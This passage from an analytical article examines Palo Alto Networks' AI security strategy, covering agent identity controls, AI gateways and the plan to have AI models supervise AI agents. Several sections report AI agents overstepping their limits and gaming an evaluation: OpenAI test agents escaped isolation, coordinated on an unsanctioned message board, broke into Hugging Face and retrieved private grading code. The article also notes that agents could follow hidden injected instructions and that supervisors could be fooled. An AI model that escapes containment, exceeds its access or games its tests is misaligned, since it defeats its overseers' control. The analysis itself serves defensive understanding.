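| Quarter ending | Customers | ARR | Arora on business use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | over 100 | no figure | "I can't think of anything but coding apps" (February) |
| April 2026 | over 300 | $100 million expected within "a couple of quarters" | moving to "enterprise-wide production" (June) |
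| July 2026 | over 800 | over $100 million | moving to "full-scale production" (September) |
| October 2026 | over 1,000 | nearly $170 million | "very early" (November) |

Arora's February remark was about business applications that generate a great deal of traffic. TechRadar's *Consumers are far outstripping enterprise for the moment* reported it more broadly, as meaning that coding was the only widespread use of AI at work. Arora also said on that call that some customers were running perhaps millions of tokens through one or two particular applications. Still, he plainly thought that businesses were behind consumers, and he compared the delay to the two or three years that companies took to move their software to the cloud.

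Arora tends to say in his prepared remarks that companies are moving AI into production, but that it is early when analysts question him. He did both on the February call and again in November, when his opening statement attributed a surge in agent traffic to "enterprises moving AI into production". Lee Klarich, the company's chief product and technology officer, then told the analysts that coding was the first use to become somewhat common in production and that the vast majority of others were still in experiments, pilots or development. The answers to analysts are probably the better guide, since prepared remarks on an earnings call are partly meant to promote the company.

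The sales figures also fit the cautious version. The product has grown very quickly, and Arora's June forecast of $100 million in ARR came true within a quarter. But the company has nearly 70,000 network security customers, so 1,000 customers is only about 1.5 percent of them. Average ARR is less than $170,000 per customer, and the spending is uneven. On the June Palo Alto Networks call, Arora described a consulting firm that had signed a deal worth over $20 million and was running more than 2 trillion tokens a month on the platform. A handful of customers like that could account for much of the total ARR.

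The figures also cover more than protecting applications. Arora said in June that Palo Alto Networks had roughly doubled what its AI security products could do in just over nine months, partly by adding tools for agents and an AI gateway. In September he told investors on the company's call that most of the largest Prisma AIRS deals included several modules. Some of the growth therefore comes from selling a bigger product, and he has not said how much customers spend on inspecting prompts and answers.

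These numbers show that security departments want protection and have the budget for it, which supports Arora's claim that companies are worried. They don't show that Prisma AIRS has stopped attacks. Renewals over the next few years will give a little more evidence of whether customers are satisfied. But a filter that misses an injection raises no alarm, so a satisfied customer could renew without knowing what the filter missed.

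## AI agents inside the company, and the plan to have AI supervise AI

An AI agent can work on a task for hours, using its own logins, without anyone approving each step, whereas a support chatbot answers one message at a time and a person usually reads the answer. Arora's account of AI security changed in 2026 as companies began to use agents, and by November he was arguing that companies needed AI to supervise those agents.

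On the September Palo Alto Networks call, Arora named OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, as the turning point. A year earlier, he said, using AI had mostly meant typing a prompt and waiting for a reply. Then, "virtually overnight", agents arrived that run for long periods and do complex work without direct supervision. They exchange data with models, other software and other agents around the clock. Each one needs credentials, so a company has many more accounts to protect.

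The word "overnight" fits the technology better than it fits companies' use of it. Arora said in September that agent traffic through his company's cloud inspection service had grown ninefold in nine months, and in November that it had grown about ninefold in a year. He gave no starting level either time. He told an analyst in November that this growth had not yet pushed customers past the capacity they had paid for, so agents probably still made up a small part of total traffic.

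Companies are further along with coding agents. On Palo Alto Networks' November call, Arora warned that companies will readily say they use AI to write code, but when asked whether they have secured it, will answer "what do you mean". He said companies hadn't worked out how to secure Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, three popular coding tools, and he expected some of the agents these tools create to misbehave. He offered no figures.

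Suppose a programmer at the furniture shop asks a coding agent to speed up the checkout page and goes home, so nobody looks at the results until morning. The agent reads the project's files, downloads some free software and runs tests. One of the files contains a password for the live customer database. The agent might try its changes on that database simply because the password works, or it might follow instructions that an attacker hid in the downloaded software.

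### What the company added to Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks acquired much of its technology for handling this problem. It bought Koi to secure agents on employees' computers, Portkey for its AI gateway, and CyberArk, now called Idira, to manage agents' identities and permissions.

Koi's software would run on the programmer's laptop. Arora said in September that older security tools often miss the intent behind an agent's actions, and that his company could follow an agent from the first prompt to the final action and stop it along the way. More than 100 customers had signed up by then. Software has to infer intent, and it will sometimes get this wrong, because an agent opening the customer database may look much the same whether it is running a test or stealing records.

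An AI gateway is a single point that a company's AI traffic passes through, so the company can log the traffic and enforce rules on it. When the coding agent sends its model a request for the next step, the gateway could block the request if it contains the database password or if the shop hasn't approved the model. Portkey was already processing trillions of tokens a month when Arora described the purchase on the June Palo Alto Networks call. However, a gateway can't inspect traffic that goes around it, so the shop would also have to close the agent's other routes to the internet.

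In May 2026, Arora's company launched Idira, which extends the controls meant for administrators to AI agents. Each agent has its own identity, limited permissions and a record of what it did. Arora argues that companies used to guard a few administrators' accounts closely and worry less about the rest, but that any account can now be used to do serious damage because an agent can use it at machine speed. By November, Idira also worked with the gateway, which could enforce an agent's permissions while it was running.

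This is probably the most useful of the additions, for the same reason that tight permissions protect the shop's email assistant. But the shop would still have to take the live password out of the file and decide what the agent needs. Deciding that is hard when the task is open-ended, and a programmer who wants the work finished by morning may be tempted to grant too much access.

In November Arora described Prisma AIRS as a product with five parts. Discovery finds a company's models and agents, and risk assessment checks them for weaknesses, partly through AI red teaming. Protection and governance apply the company's rules to live traffic, and observability records every prompt and response. A company that has lost track of its agents may benefit more from finding them and recording their activity than from blocking traffic. But recording every prompt raises the same privacy problem as logging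 what employees type into chatbots.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

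According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Arora told investors in September that rogue agents had compromised systems at several leading AI labs that summer. In one case, he said, an agent had escaped its closed test environment and exploited vulnerabilities because "its access had never been properly restricted". He didn't name the incident, but later on the call he mentioned customers who wanted to keep their own agents from "running to Hugging Face". He called the underlying problem an identity crisis and presented Idira as the solution.

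By November, Arora was drawing his other lesson from Hugging Face, that deterministic controls can't cover everything an agent might do. His answer this time was supervisory models and Applied Compute.

The investigators' findings partly support both explanations. Proper isolation would have kept the agents off the message board and away from Hugging Face, so Arora was right in September that access was central. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. But if Arora was referring to the Hugging Face incident, his description of a single escaped agent was too simple. Hundreds of agents were working together, and checking each one's permissions separately might not have revealed this.

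That cooperation is the best evidence for his November explanation, since few people writing rules for a hacking test would have thought to forbid it. But he overstated his point. A closed network cuts the agent off from the outside world whatever it tries to do, so nobody has to anticipate each forbidden action, as they would with a block list. The incident shows that isolation can fail and that companies need to test it. Neither account shows that a supervisory model would have stopped the attack.

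Each of Arora's explanations also gave investors a reason to approve of a recent acquisition. Palo Alto Networks had completed its purchase of CyberArk earlier in the year, and it announced the Applied Compute deal on the day of the November call. Arora may have pursued both deals because he had understood the problem.

### The argument for buying Applied Compute

Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced on 18 November that it had agreed to buy Applied Compute, which three former OpenAI researchers founded in 2025. The startup helps companies retrain and run open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can adapt them. The price is $4.5 billion in stock, almost 40 percent above the startup's valuation earlier that month, according to *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026). Regulators still have to clear the deal, which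 Palo Alto Networks expects to close between February and April 2027.

Arora's argument for the deal is that if fixed rules aren't enough, something has to judge an agent's behavior as it happens, which requires knowing how the agent should behave. He said of an application built by somebody else, "I don't know how it's supposed to behave because I didn't train it." He concluded that the team that trains an application should train the model that supervises it at the same time, and that his company must sell training if it wants to sell good supervision.

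He is right that the same action can be normal for one agent and alarming for another. At the furniture shop, an agent that schedules deliveries may need to open 300 customers' orders in an hour, while an agent that answers email should never do so. The people who trained an agent have seen many examples of correct work and know which tests it failed, so they start with more information than an outsider does.

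But much of this knowledge comes from the customer. The shop decides who can have a refund and which records an agent may open, and it has to explain this to Applied Compute before training begins. It could give a separate supplier the same explanation and the test results, as well as the model itself if it is open-weight. Arora's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of model Applied Compute retrains.

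Using one team for both jobs also has drawbacks. Trainers who misunderstand the refund policy will probably teach the same mistake to the application and its supervisor. They also have a commercial reason to avoid finding faults in their own work, which is why companies hire outside auditors to check their accounts. On the same call, Arora said that trusting language models would require people to "independently verify, explain and audit" them. A supervisor from the supplier that trained the application wouldn't be independent, and Arora didn't say who would do the independent checks.

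But Arora also said that OpenAI had just agreed to give four companies early access to its models so that they could study how the models behave and report any misbehavior. If these companies can do this well for models that OpenAI trained, a supervisor needs good access to a model more than it needs to have trained it. OpenAI had also trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so training an agent is not enough to keep it under control.

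The argument is also hard to reconcile with Prisma AIRS, which protects applications that other people built. Dina quotes Arora as saying that every company will run a mix of open and closed models and that "every one of those models needs to be secured". His company doesn't train the closed ones. If whoever trains a model has to supervise it, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic should supervise those. Yet Klarich told Garfinkle that he didn't believe companies would trust the big AI labs with their cybersecurity.

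Arora would probably reply that Prisma AIRS is useful even without a supervisory model. On the call he said that finding a customer's AI systems was easy, and he described a single point for enforcing rules as part of the same defense. Supervision would add to these functions. This is a fair answer, but customers who don't let his company train their applications may never get supervision in the form he thinks will work.

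### Who is using open-weight models

The deal will pay off only if many companies want to train and run open-weight models. On the November call, Arora said, without giving a source, that these models had gone from under 5 percent of token traffic to more than 60 percent in a year. He took this as an early sign that companies want sovereignty and control over their AI.

The closest public match is data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects developers' applications to models from many suppliers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11 percent of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29 percent in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* gives a share of 36 percent for July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives 56 percent for August. The share reached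 a record 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Data from OpenRouter, another gateway, fits Arora's figures less well. The investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share of its classified tokens at 69.1 percent, but NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports that the share was already about a third in late 2025, far above Arora's starting figure.

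If Arora was relying on Vercel's data, his figure covers only the traffic that developers send through one company's gateway. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that connect to a lab without a gateway. It probably also leaves out most models that companies run on their own servers, the kind of use he associates with sovereignty. An application that reaches DeepSeek through Vercel still sends its data to somebody else's servers.

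Price is a likelier reason for much of the growth. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of the gateway's tokens but less than 4 percent of spending. In July their share of spending was still only about 9 percent. According to Constellation Research, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June. The growth is very fast, but it is weak evidence of how many large companies will pay to train their own models. Applied Compute's revenue is better evidence. It reached $100 million a year within 18 months of the startup's founding, and Palo Alto Networks expects the business to add more than $1 billion of ARR by fiscal 2029.

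### Neutrality towards AI suppliers

On the November call, Citigroup analyst Fatima Boolani asked Arora how the deal would affect his company's neutral, "Switzerland-esque" position among AI suppliers, since it might now compete with some of its customers and partners. Arora replied that the deal would bring in scarce AI skills and his sales force would help Applied Compute grow. Before building a Switzerland product, he said, "let's make sure your Apple product works well", meaning that one supplier should first provide everything from finding AI systems to judging their behavior. He also joked that his company would build a language model too.

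This explains why he wants the business but doesn't answer her question about competition. The company has a lot at stake on both sides. By June, one leading AI lab was paying it more than $200 million a year for software that monitors the lab's computing systems. In September, Arora said the company was the first certified commercial partner for Mythos 5, and told Boolani that security companies and AI labs would be "enjoying this feast together".

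Prisma AIRS assesses the risks of the models customers use, and Palo Alto Networks, which makes it, will soon earn more when those customers choose an open-weight model that the company can retrain. There is no sign that this has biased the assessments, but customers should ask how the company makes them.

### Whether AI can supervise AI

By early December 2026, neither Palo Alto Networks nor Applied Compute had published a test of the planned supervisory models. Arora's June warning about false alarms also applies to these models. Specialized training may reduce them, but a supervisor that watches long tasks has to be extremely accurate.

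Suppose the programmer's agent takes 500 harmless actions in a night and its supervisor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of a night without a false alarm is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, so the supervisor would interrupt harmless work on roughly four nights in ten. With one error in 10,000, it would do so on about one night in 20.

An attacker may also be able to fool both models at once. The supervisor has to read much of what the agent reads, so hidden instructions can target it too. If both models started from the same open-weight model, they may fail in the same situations.

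Anthropic has the advantages that Arora wants, since it trained its Claude models and can examine their internal workings. Its interpretability team has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools as a basis for monitors in production. But Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This doesn't show that Arora's AI supervisors will fail, since they may work differently, but it is a good reason to keep strict permissions in place alongside them.
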